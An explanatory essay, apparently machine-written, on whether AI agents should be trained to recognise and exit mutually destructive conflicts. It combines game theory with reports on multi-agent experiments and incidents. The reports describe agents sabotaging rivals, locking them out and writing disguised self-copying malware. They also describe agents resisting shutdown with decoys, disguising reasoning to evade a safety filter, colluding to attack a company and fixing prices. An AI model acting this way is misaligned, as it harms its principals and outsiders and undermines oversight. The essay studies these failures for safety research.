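# Should AI agents be trained to recognize and exit mutually destructive conflicts?

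## What counts as a mutually destructive conflict between AI agents?

A mutually destructive conflict is a contest that leaves every party worse off than some settlement they could have reached. Examples include many wars and a lawsuit that uses up the disputed inheritance. AI agents now buy, sell, negotiate and write software alongside one another, so they can get into such conflicts too. Some researchers want developers to train agents to notice when they are in one and get out.

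An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. Most current agents consist of a language model, which produces text, connected to tools for running code, sending messages or spending money. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "agent" only for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but notes that the line is not always clear. The principal is whoever the agent acts for, such as a shopper, a company or a ministry. An agent rarely has anything of its own at stake in a conflict, so if it gives way, the principal bears the loss.

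Developers shape agents partly by reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward signal gives the result a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing an action in each situation) so that high-scoring actions become more common. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents*, a unit of an online course, gives a small example. Two friends each pick a concert, Bach or Stravinsky, without talking first. If both go to Bach, the Bach lover scores 2 and the other scores 1; if both go to Stravinsky, the scores are reversed; if they split up, both score 0. To train an agent against a friend whose habits never change, a developer lets it play a hundred or a thousand times with different policies and keeps the policy that scored highest. Against a friend who always goes to Bach, a Stravinsky-loving agent would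 learn to go to Bach too, since it would score 1 instead of 0. The procedure doesn't count the friend's score, so the agent learns to accommodate the friend only when doing so raises its own score.

### Mixed motives and the Pareto frontier

The two friends want partly the same thing and partly different things, which makes theirs a mixed-motive setting. Such settings fall between games of pure common interest, where whatever helps one player helps the others, and games of pure conflict, such as chess, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) argue in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that games of pure conflict are rare. If two players have two moves each, and games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four outcomes, there are 144 different games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. With a third player, pure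 conflict nearly disappears, because two of the three can usually gain by teaming up against the other.

An outcome lies on the Pareto frontier if no change could make one party better off without making another worse off. For the two friends, going to Bach together and going to Stravinsky together are both on the frontier. Going to different concerts is not, because both friends would be happier going to either concert together.

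For Hammond and colleagues, agents with mixed motives are in conflict whenever they end up off the Pareto frontier. Wars and legal disputes count, but so do cases that people wouldn't ordinarily call fighting, such as users emptying a fishery or countries loosening their laws to keep up with one another. In one of their examples, an AI assistant books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If enough people own such an assistant, the restaurants will be fully booked but half empty, even though nobody bears anyone ill will. They know that "conflict" usually means something narrower, but they wanted a term that would distinguish these cases from failures among agents with identical goals.

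A *mutually destructive* conflict is narrower than an outcome off the Pareto frontier in two respects. The parties must act against one another, and every party must end up worse off than it could have. An outcome is off the frontier if even one party could gain without making the others worse off. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* uses nearly the same standard, defining a conflict as "costly" if all the agents involved would prefer some other outcome. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) The comparison is made after the fact, so even a decisive victory can qualify, because both winner and loser would have preferred the same transfer of territory without the battle.

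This leaves open whose preferences count. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* distinguishes conflict that is bad by human standards from conflict that is bad by the AI systems' own standards. Conflict is usually bad by both, but not always. A purely spiteful agent may lose nothing by fighting, and the same may be true of an agent that would rather punish its opponent forever than accept any settlement except its favourite. Clifton thinks such extremes are unlikely, though milder versions still reduce the range of deals that an agent prefers to a fight. For an agent that acts on someone else's behalf, the natural measure is the principal's interest. The agent may destroy things its principal values and still earn full reward if the reward didn't account for them.

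### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of how sensible parties end up off the frontier. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which was interested in game theory because it might apply to nuclear strategy. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess.

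The same game can arise when two agents, A and B, run jobs on one server for different companies. Each can leave the other's jobs alone (cooperate) or kill them to free up capacity (defect). The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the vocabulary of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 5 is the temptation, 3 the reward, 1 the punishment and 0 the sucker's payoff. If B cooperates, A gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. A does better by defecting either way, and the same holds for B, so both defect and get 1 when they could have had 3. A can reach this point without disliking B or knowing B's payoffs. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium,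 meaning a pair of moves from which neither player can gain by changing its own move alone. It is hard to leave because whoever stops defecting first gets 0.

Mutual defection is the only one of the four outcomes that lies off the Pareto frontier. The two lopsided outcomes are on it, because any change would make the winner worse off. So under the definition, an agent that lets its rival kill its jobs round after round has ended the conflict, even though its principal gets nothing. A principal must therefore want more from an agent than a return to the frontier.

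Repeating the game can remove the advantage of defecting. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *p* of another, and that both agents follow grim trigger, a rule under which each cooperates until the other defects and then defects in every later round. An agent that keeps cooperating earns 3 a round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*). One that defects now earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well when *p* is 1/2 or more, which means the expected number of rounds is at least two.

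Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both agents know which round is the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting in it. Since both will defect in the last round anyway, neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Even with no known end, permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Grim trigger also can't recover from mistakes. If one agent mistakes a crashed job for sabotage, the two will fight until the game ends.

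Tit for tat copies the other player's last move. It won the computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod described in his 1984 book *The Evolution of Cooperation*, partly because it punished a defection but went back to cooperating once the other player did. However, a single misread move can lead two tit-for-tat players to keep retaliating in turn, so that they average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A version that ignores a few defections in a hundred can break this cycle, and it does slightly better against some mixes of opponents.

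Real conflicts fit the table to varying degrees. Sabotage between agents that share a system fits closely, since each gains by disabling the other's work whatever the other does, but both lose when both do it. An arms race fits if each side would rather arm even when it is sure the other won't. It doesn't fit if the sides arm only out of fear, because reassurance alone could then bring peace. A price war fits only if we leave out the customers, who gain what the sellers lose.

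### Competition, failed coordination and collusion

The price war shows that the result of the frontier test depends on who is included in it. Two companies bidding for a contract would be better off as a pair if neither tried very hard. Dafoe and colleagues point out that societies forbid such agreements because competition rewards effort, brings out private information and moves resources to where they do most good. Hammond and colleagues accordingly ask first whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate, and only then how far their goals overlap. Conflict is a failure to cooperate where cooperation was desirable. Judging whether it was desirable means considering outsiders' interests, which a payoff table for the contestants leaves out. It also matters how the agents compete. Making a better product hurts the losing rival but helps the buyer, whereas deleting a rival's product helps only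 the saboteur, and nobody benefits once both sides do it.

Agents can also fail when they share a goal, which Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination. They adapted one copy of a language model to American driving conventions, under which cars pull to the right for an ambulance, and another to conventions they attribute to India, under which cars pull to the left. When the two shared a simulated road, they failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for unadapted models. Neither stood to gain from blocking the ambulance, and a single message would have solved the problem because agents with the same goal have no reason to lie about which way they will turn. In a mixed-motive setting, an agent might have a reason to send a false message.

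Collusion is the opposite failure, in which agents cooperate at the expense of someone outside the group. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case that came to light in August 2026. OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests set up a hidden message board in the file names of a compromised software repository and coordinated a real attack on the company Hugging Face. Commercial collusion can look more innocent. In a pricing game described in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Claude agents with a private channel agreed on price floors within three rounds, and one reasoned that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". For the sellers, this was a successful exit from a conflict. Training that rewards agents for making peace would therefore need a way to distinguish collusion from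 exits that don't harm outsiders.

### Three ways out

An agent can leave a conflict by agreeing to a truce, standing down alone, or handing the dispute to a human or another arbiter. These options differ in what they require from others and in what the principal loses.

Anthropic gave agents incompatible jobs on a shared server, and they sabotaged one another. It classified an episode as a truce only if all the agents agreed to a resolution, as passivity if all but one refused to go on, and as force if one agent locked the others out. Force stops the fighting because one agent wins, so it isn't an exit from the conflict.

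An agent can stand down without anyone's consent, but what it loses by doing so depends on what it can take with it. Game theorists have studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma with a third move, opting out, that gives both players a payoff between punishment and reward, say 2. Against a defector, an agent then gets 0 for cooperating, 1 for defecting and 2 for leaving. Mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, because either side gains by leaving, but both may stay away and forgo the 3 they could each have had by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a baboon that grooms itself when it cannot count on a partner to return the favour. The baboon still gets groomed, but an agent that stops fighting on a shared server leaves its jobs where the rival can still kill them, so it gets 0, the same as if it had cooperated with a defector. Whether an agent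 can leave without a large loss therefore depends on its environment as much as on its willingness to leave.

An agent that refers the dispute to a human can stop without giving up its principal's claim. Some of Anthropic's agents did this when they cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. Referral takes time and requires someone with authority over both sides. Agents that work for the same company have such a person, but agents that work for rival companies may have only a court.

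### Where the question came from

Writing about the risk that capable AI systems might fight one another, even while serving their owners faithfully, is fairly recent. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda that the Center on Long-Term Risk began publishing in December 2019, drew heavily on theories of why states go to war. The group works to prevent suffering on a vast scale, and it was most concerned about strategic threats, in which a powerful AI system, or a person equipped with one, extorts others by threatening what they value. The agenda therefore examines credible promises and ways of bargaining that do not end in violence.

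*Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, written mostly by researchers at the AI company DeepMind, followed in December 2020 and gave the field its name. It argued that AI researchers had spent too long on games of pure conflict, like chess and go. It found that 10 to 15 per cent of the references to multi-agent work in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers concerned pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics papers. The paper also distinguished the "vertical" problem of making an agent do what its principal intends, which most safety research addresses, from "horizontal" problems between parties who each have a claim to consideration. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal ones. Hammond and colleagues took up that point in 2025 in the Cooperative AI Foundation's first technical report, which catalogued specific ways in which groups of agents could go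 wrong.

Clifton argues that even very capable agents may fight when they cannot make credible promises or verify what the other side tells them. Anthropic concluded from its experiments that making individual models smarter or better aligned does not by itself produce coordination. Training might make agents more willing to settle. The main worries are that rivals will exploit an agent known to back down, and that agents good at making peace will also be good at colluding. Anderson adds that training agents to resist exploitation may make them more stubborn and more prone to conflict. Dafoe and colleagues note that cooperative skills, such as understanding the other side and making binding commitments, are equally useful for making threats. The Cooperative AI Foundation suspects that most people would prefer an assistant that protects their own interests to one that always puts the common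 good first.

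## Do AI agents get into such conflicts when nobody tells them to fight?

AI agents do fight without being told to, at least when their users want incompatible things. In its shared-server experiment of August 2026, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language, but didn't tell them about one another. The agents noticed that something was interfering with their work, mistook it for deliberate sabotage and began sabotaging one another.

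The software was a backend, the part of an application that runs on a server. TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* reports that it was in Python and that the three target languages were Go, Rust and TypeScript. Each agent worked from its own virtual machine (a simulated computer), and all three had root access to a fourth machine that held the backend. Root access is full administrative control, including the power to shut other users out. The three agents in each run were copies of the same model. Anthropic did 120 runs per model and watched each run for four hours.

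The Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *클로드 에이전트 3개 붙이자 자가복제 악성코드로 서로 공격*, lists six models from Anthropic's Claude family, which makes 720 runs in all. The models were Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Opus models are more capable than Sonnet models, and Mythos models are more capable than Opus models. Within each line, a higher number means a later generation.

All six models fought. The agents disabled one another's accounts and programs, protected their own work, and wrote self-copying malicious code, some of it disguised as another agent's. The attacks grew more aggressive as the runs went on.

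Anthropic traces this to persistence, which is usually welcome in an agent. An agent keeps going until it finishes or gets stuck, and newer models can work for longer partly because they overcome more obstacles without help. On the shared server, the obstacle was another agent. Instructions also have unstated limits, and an agent that takes its instructions literally will miss them. Someone who asks for new shoes still cares about the size and the price, and someone who wants a backend in Rust presumably doesn't want a colleague's account disabled to get it.

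Security specialists who spoke to TechRadar were not surprised. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, said conflict was foreseeable when autonomous systems are given competing objectives and the means to act. Jeremiah Fowler, a security researcher, thought two agents could cause a security incident simply because neither understood the other's intent or authority. If the fighting was predictable, how it ended is more informative, because that differed a great deal between models.

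### How the fights ended

Besides force, passivity and truce, Anthropic had a fourth class, *not settled*, for runs that were still unresolved when the four hours were up. A truce is the most demanding outcome because all three agents must agree to stand down or to some other arrangement. Force requires only one agent with enough skill and access to lock the others out. Passivity requires two agents to give up, but no agreement from the third.

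Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 runs (98 per cent). Sonnet 5 came second, according to *notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's commentary on the forum LessWrong. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did worst, with most of their runs ending by force or never settling, and dozens still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

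The unsettled runs are the clearest examples of mutually destructive conflict. A backend that three agents keep overwriting is of little use to any of their users, and each user would have done better if the agents had stopped early and asked which language to use. The runs that ended by force are less clear-cut because one user may have got the language they wanted, though even that user's agent spent time on attacks instead of programming.

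### Truces that began with a lockout

The 98 per cent figure understates how aggressive Mythos 5 was. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent first won outright by locking the others out, then reversed the lockout and made a truce with them. Anthropic counted these runs as truces because that is how they ended.

Anthropic explains the lockouts by saying that a model that is better at carrying out tasks is also quicker to carry out forceful ones. Weaker models could spend hours trading sabotage, whereas the Mythos models often managed to shut their rivals out before any settlement. Some of them did so to limit the damage as well as to win. One Mythos Preview agent described a lockout in its reasoning as "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless fight that would make the server unusable.

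It is less certain why the winners then relented. Anthropic's general account of the truces suggests that they realized the other agents were colleagues with their own instructions rather than saboteurs, and so had no good reason to keep them locked out. The pause in the fighting may also have made this realization easier.

*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment, argues that these runs show why the decision to stop can't be left to the agents. The agents corrected themselves without help, which is a point in their favor. But the reversal depended entirely on the winner, since the agents it had locked out could do little to bring it about. On a live system, even a short lockout might do harm that an apology wouldn't repair.

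### What the settled runs had in common

In the runs where agents stopped fighting on their own, they realized that the others were following conflicting orders and weren't hostile. Anthropic hadn't given them a way to talk to each other, so they left notes in text files and in the messages attached to code changes. Many apologized, removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to intervene. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers "have behaved with integrity" and that it had not.

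This change of view affects what an agent should do next. A saboteur will presumably keep attacking whatever its victim does, so the victim's best defence is to disable it. A colleague with a different instruction attacks only to carry out that instruction. If one side stops, the other has less reason to attack, and someone with authority over both can decide which instruction stands. At first, the agent can't tell which it is facing, because it sees only that its work is gone.

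Anthropic suspects that an agent needs two things to get out of such a fight. One is the habit of asking what others believe and want, predicting how they will react, and using that prediction to decide what to do. Anthropic blames the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 on their repeated failure to do this. Both models kept escalating and cited their instructions as justification.

The other is knowing when to stop. Developers want agents to make decisions and finish long tasks without supervision, but also to break off and ask a human when the situation is ambiguous. Anthropic treats this as an open problem, because an agent independent enough to work through the night can also keep fighting that long. Considering other minds wouldn't be enough on its own, because an agent could understand that its rival was an innocent colleague and still decide that finishing the job came first.

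Anthropic based these suspicions on how the runs went. To test them directly, researchers could change only one condition, for instance by telling the agents at the start that colleagues with other instructions might be using the server. If Sonnet 4.6 then stopped fighting, the main problem was that it hadn't considered the others. If it kept fighting, it was more likely unwilling to stop.

### Does a more capable model make peace more often?

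Anthropic says that neither ingredient comes automatically with capability. Mythos 5 seems at first to contradict this. It made the most truces, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of the model, calls it the most capable model the company had ever trained.

Another of Anthropic's August experiments gives some support to the idea that capability helps. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and only individual agents knew the facts that favoured the right one. To succeed, an agent had to realize that the others lacked something it knew, and the others had to believe it. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups of other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was right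 nearly every time, so the groups mainly failed at sharing and weighing what their members knew. Those skills are close to what Anthropic means by considering other minds, and performance rose with general ability.

But the ranking below Mythos 5 doesn't follow capability. Sonnet 5, a lower-tier model, came second in truces, ahead of both Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. According to the LessWrong notes, comparing Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview also counts against the idea that smarter models are always better at making peace. The same mismatch appeared when Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game over 12 hours. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided clashes mostly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 worked on files that other agents had written and still got most of its changes accepted.

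The ranking also doesn't follow alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. Mythos 5 made more truces than Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8. But in the system card, Anthropic rated it slightly behind Mythos Preview on broad tests of alignment, and somewhat more prone than Opus 4.8 to reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Those tests mostly cover how one model deals with users and tools, so they may not show how it treats other agents.

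The age of the models fits the results better. The two oldest, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, did worst, and the two newest, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, did best. Anthropic's training may have changed between generations in a way that caused this, perhaps unintentionally. If so, training can affect how agents handle such conflicts, which is relevant to whether developers should train for it deliberately. But six models from one company are too few to separate the effect of newer training from that of greater ability.

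The lockouts suggest that the Mythos models often used force before they understood the situation, or understood it and used force anyway. So capability may help an agent understand its rivals without making it stop any sooner, and it certainly makes the agent better at winning in the meantime. Anthropic's claim holds up if "automatically" is read strictly, because although the most capable model made peace most often, a less capable one came second.

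### The limits of the experiment

The researchers built the conflict into the experiment. Three users wanted the same backend in different languages, so the agents could not satisfy all of them. *The Agents Called a Truce* therefore compares the experiment to a stress test, which can show what happens once a conflict exists but not how often one arises. With 120 runs, the truce rate for Mythos 5 is accurate to within a few percentage points for this set-up, but it can't be used to estimate how often agents fight or reach a truce in real work.

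Root access also mattered, because without it agents could still have overwritten one another's work but would have found it much harder to lock anyone out. Most of the runs that ended by force might then have ended differently, perhaps in a truce or a longer fight. Companies normally try to give a program only the permissions its task requires, and Fowler recommended the same rule for agents.

All the agents in a run were also copies of one model, and copies tend to think alike. In an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their line of work exactly the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could communicate all settled on one strategy and then defected at the same moment, which ruined their scores. On the shared server, this similarity could have made the conflict worse, because three copies might all become suspicious at once,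 or better, because if one proposed a truce, the other two would probably agree. An agent that meets a rival from another company can't count on that agreement. These runs also don't show whether Mythos 5 would have made peace with Opus 4.6, which might have kept attacking.

Finally, no human stepped in during the experiment, though several agents asked for one. In an office, somebody might have answered within minutes and told two of them to stop. The experiment therefore probably overstates how long conflicts would last under good supervision when agents ask for help. If an agent never asks, supervision wouldn't shorten the conflict unless someone happened to be watching.

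Some of the truces also involved agents giving up what their users had asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers conceded.

### Conflicts that nobody set up

Anthropic writes that a behaviour it had observed in real use inspired the experiment, but it doesn't name the case. A good candidate is the "multiagent turf war" described in the system card for Mythos 5, which came out two months earlier. Anthropic found this one unplanned conflict by monitoring most of the traffic between its own staff, its tests and its models.

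The agents in this case had been solving mathematics problems. A fault in the software that launched them caused some to start in the same working directory. They shared files, tools and a limit on how many requests they could send. Many began shutting down the agents they shared these resources with. They also tried to avoid being shut down themselves, some by using disguises and decoys.

Unlike the agents on the shared server, these had no contradictory orders. Each could solve its own problem without stopping the others from solving theirs. They fought because of how they happened to share a workspace, and separate directories would have removed most of the friction. This makes the case more worrying than the experiment in one respect, since companies can avoid giving agents contradictory orders more easily than they can avoid every mistake in launching them.

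Some of these agents also misread what was happening. When other agents attacked them, they concluded that an automatic safety filter was shutting them down because of words in their reasoning, so they started to disguise their vocabulary. Agents on the shared server had made the opposite mistake, taking innocent interference for an attack. Neither mistake would have been likely if the agents had known who else was there.

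The model in this case was Mythos 5, which later made truces in 98 per cent of the shared-server runs. Evidently, a model can fight in one environment even if it nearly always makes peace in another.

Anthropic describes such fights as very rare. It reports other problems, such as agents getting around restrictions, in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses, and these fights were rarer still. But that rate depends on how often agents share a workspace. If most of the monitored agents worked alone, few of them could have fought. A more useful figure would be the share of accidental encounters that turned into fights, which Anthropic does not report.

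Anderson interprets the shared-server experiment as a case of overeagerness. As reinforcement learning becomes more aggressive, Anderson expects that increasingly subtle mistakes could cause surprising conflicts even where agents are supposed to be cooperating. The mathematics case fits that description well. In the best-known incidents of 2026, however, agents cooperated when they should have been working separately. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face together, and Anderson describes copies of Mythos 5 that used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

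Agents that share a goal can still get in one another's way without any hostility. Anthropic's engineers had a group of agents work on one codebase, and it went smoothly until the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so the effort was wasted. With better tools, this kind of cooperation can work on a large scale. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes 1,000 agents that jointly reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using a shared database and several layers of safety controls. Claude Fable 5.2 is newer than any model on the shared server, but its agents all had the same goal, so the result is little evidence of how they would behave if their goals clashed.

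*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, November 2026) tested agents in situations closer to ordinary working life. In its four environments, simulated users gave everyday tasks to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba. The users had to share something, such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

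The problems were less dramatic than malicious code. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people, and some teams stalled as they grew. These behaviours varied considerably by model and environment, so they aren't peculiar to Claude, and a result for one model may not hold for another. One remedy is relevant to Anthropic's point about considering other minds. Paliskara and colleagues rescued more failed food orders by preventing agents from ordering until they had read their messages than by running the task again, so at least some of those agents had failed because they acted before finding out what the others wanted.

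## Why do parties fail to reach a deal that both would prefer to fighting?

Ignorance explains some of these fights, but parties who know a good deal about each other also fight. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, asks why sensible leaders don't agree on a division before a war, since even the winner would have preferred the same gains without fighting.

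Fearon thought that most of the usual explanations fail to answer this question. The lack of a world government explains why states can attack one another, but not why they would choose to fight when a deal would do less damage. It also isn't enough that each side expects to gain more from a war than it loses, because a deal might give it even more.

### The deals that beat a fight

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*. Fighting reduces A's payoff by *a* and B's by *b*, whoever wins. So on average, a fight gives A *p* − *a* and gives B 1 − *p* − *b*.

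Now take a deal that gives A a share *x* and B the rest. A prefers the deal to fighting if *x* is more than *p* − *a*. B prefers it if 1 − *x* is more than 1 − *p* − *b*, or equivalently if *x* is less than *p* + *b*. Both sides therefore prefer any deal with *x* between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The width of this range is *a* + *b*, the total cost of fighting, so such deals exist whenever fighting costs anything.

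If *p* is 0.6, *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.15, a fight is worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B, and destroys the remaining 0.25. Any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 leaves both better off. A more lopsided contest shifts this range but doesn't eliminate it. If A had a 90 per cent chance of winning, B would rather give up the whole prize than fight.

The argument assumes that the parties don't enjoy gambling, that they can divide the prize, and that they suffer the damage from fighting themselves. Fearon set aside wars whose leaders collect the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the damage. This case may be common with AI agents, because their principals suffer the damage. If neither agent's reward includes that damage, *a* and *b* are zero for them, and the range shrinks to the single point 0.6. Their principals would still gain from any deal between 0.5 and 0.75, but the agents would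 have almost no room to find one. Including the damage in the rewards would restore the range, though the other causes of conflict would still apply.

### Private information

Suppose B doesn't know how strong A is. A's chance of winning is either 0.5 (weak) or 0.8 (strong), with equal probability, and only A knows which. The costs are the same as before. B makes one final offer, which A can accept or answer with a fight. A expects to get 0.4 from fighting if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, so it accepts only an offer of at least that much.

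| B's offer to A | A is weak | A is strong | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | A accepts, B keeps 0.3 | A accepts, B keeps 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | A accepts, B keeps 0.6 | A fights, B gets 0.05 | 0.325 |

Offering 0.7 always secures peace, but B does slightly better on average by offering 0.4, even though this leads to a fight half the time. B knowingly takes the risk that A is strong and will refuse, because a weak A would accept less than 0.7. The gamble lowers the expected total for the two sides from 1 to 0.875.

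B would offer enough to satisfy even a strong A if the numbers were slightly different, with the probability that A is strong above about 55 per cent or B's cost of fighting above 0.2. Even when B gambles on a smaller offer, whether they fight depends on whether A is actually strong. *War Is in the Error Term* argues on such grounds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

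B can't learn whether A is strong by asking, because both kinds of A would give the same answer. If B believed the answer, a weak A would say that it was strong and collect 0.7 instead of 0.4. Fearon proves a similar result for a model in which the side with the secret can make any announcement it likes before the other side makes its demand. If the announcement itself doesn't change either side's payoff, the risk of war generally stays the same.

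He finds this pattern in July 1914. Russian officials told Germany that they would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but German leaders discounted the warning because Russia had reason to give it even if it was bluffing. A warning is more believable when it comes with a step that a bluffing state would be unwilling to take. This is why states mobilize troops or stake their reputations, though these steps can themselves make war more likely.

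A side may also be unable to reveal its strength without losing some of it. Before the war of 1904, Russia expected to beat Japan easily, while Japan's chief of staff thought his country had a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew from its spies how weak the Russian position was. Revealing its plan of attack might have won Japan concessions, but it would also have helped Russia defeat the plan.

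### The limits of any bargaining procedure

In the example, an arbitrator could prevent every fight by proposing that A get 0.7. Both kinds of A would accept, and so would B if its only alternative were to fight without knowing A's strength, for an average payoff of 0.2. So that conflict comes partly from the rules, which let B try for more. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), by the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, showed that in some settings no change of rules can secure every deal that would benefit both sides.

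They considered a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but knows only that the other's value is drawn at random from a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap. An ideal procedure would produce a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. They proved that no procedure can do this if both parties act in their own interest, both are free to stay out, and no outsider subsidizes them. The reason is much the same as before. The buyer gains by understating the object's value and the seller by overstating it, and paying both enough to be honest takes more money than the sale generates.

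When both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the subsidy would have to be at least 1/6. Without it, even under the best procedure, no sale takes place when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by less than 1/4. In one such procedure, both sides name a price at the same time and, if the buyer's is higher, trade at the average. Suppose the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer. In equilibrium the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they miss a sale that would have benefited both. About 44 per cent of worthwhile sales fail in this way, but these are the least valuable ones, so the two parties still get about 84 per cent of the possible gains.

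The theorem doesn't cover cases like the one with two kinds of A, and Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example with two possible values on each side in which a fixed price works perfectly. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value, private information destroys at most half of the possible gains. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia) finds that perfect trade becomes possible if the parties dislike risk enough. Still, the theorem shows that some failures come from the parties' incentives, which would be the same for cleverer bargainers.

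### Promises that nobody can enforce

Secrets are a poor explanation for long wars. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the two sides usually know each other's strength quite well. Better information can even make war more likely. Britain, for example, became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Powell instead points to the commitment problem, in which both sides know that a good deal exists, but one of them would later have a reason to break it.

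The main case is a shift in power. Suppose the prize yields a benefit of 1 in every round, and a fight destroys a fraction *d* of all the benefits and gives the rest to the winner. A's chance of winning is *p* now but will rise to *p* + Δ in the next round and stay there.

If B fights now, it gets (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) a round on average. If it waits, A will soon be able to get (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*) a round by fighting and will accept nothing less. From then on, B can keep at most 1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*). B might get the whole payout in the first round, but that hardly matters if it cares about later rounds almost as much as the present one. B therefore fights now if

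(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) > 1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*),

which simplifies to Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. In other words, a patient B attacks when the coming shift would take more from it than the fight would destroy.

Suppose a fight destroys 20 per cent of the prize and A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.3 to 0.7. B gets 0.56 a round by fighting now and at most 0.44 a round later if it waits, so it attacks. Both would prefer a deal in which A takes only 0.34 a round for ever, because A would get 0.34 instead of 0.24 and B would get 0.66 instead of 0.56. But once A is strong, it can get 0.56 by fighting, so B has no reason to think that A will settle for 0.34. If A's chance were going to rise only to 0.5, B could keep 0.6 a round by waiting and would not attack.

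Fearon points out that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept, not because it expects a later attack. Neither side has private information here, and neither is greedier than the other.

An advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first but only 0.45 if B does, with the original costs of 0.1 for A and 0.15 for B. A's expected payoff from attacking first is 0.65 and B's is 0.4. These add up to more than 1, so any division leaves at least one side better off attacking. Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shoot-out, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeating the game doesn't help as it can in a prisoner's dilemma, because the victim won't be around to retaliate. Powell treats this as another shift in power,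 since a side that keeps talking gives its opponent the chance to strike first. Root access probably created a first-strike advantage on Anthropic's shared server.

### Indivisible prizes and rival ideas of fairness

Some prizes seem impossible to share, such as a throne or a backend that can be written in only one language. Fearon accepted that such prizes could in principle cause a war but doubted that they often did, because the parties can usually add money or other issues to the deal. They can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have reportedly used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among their families.

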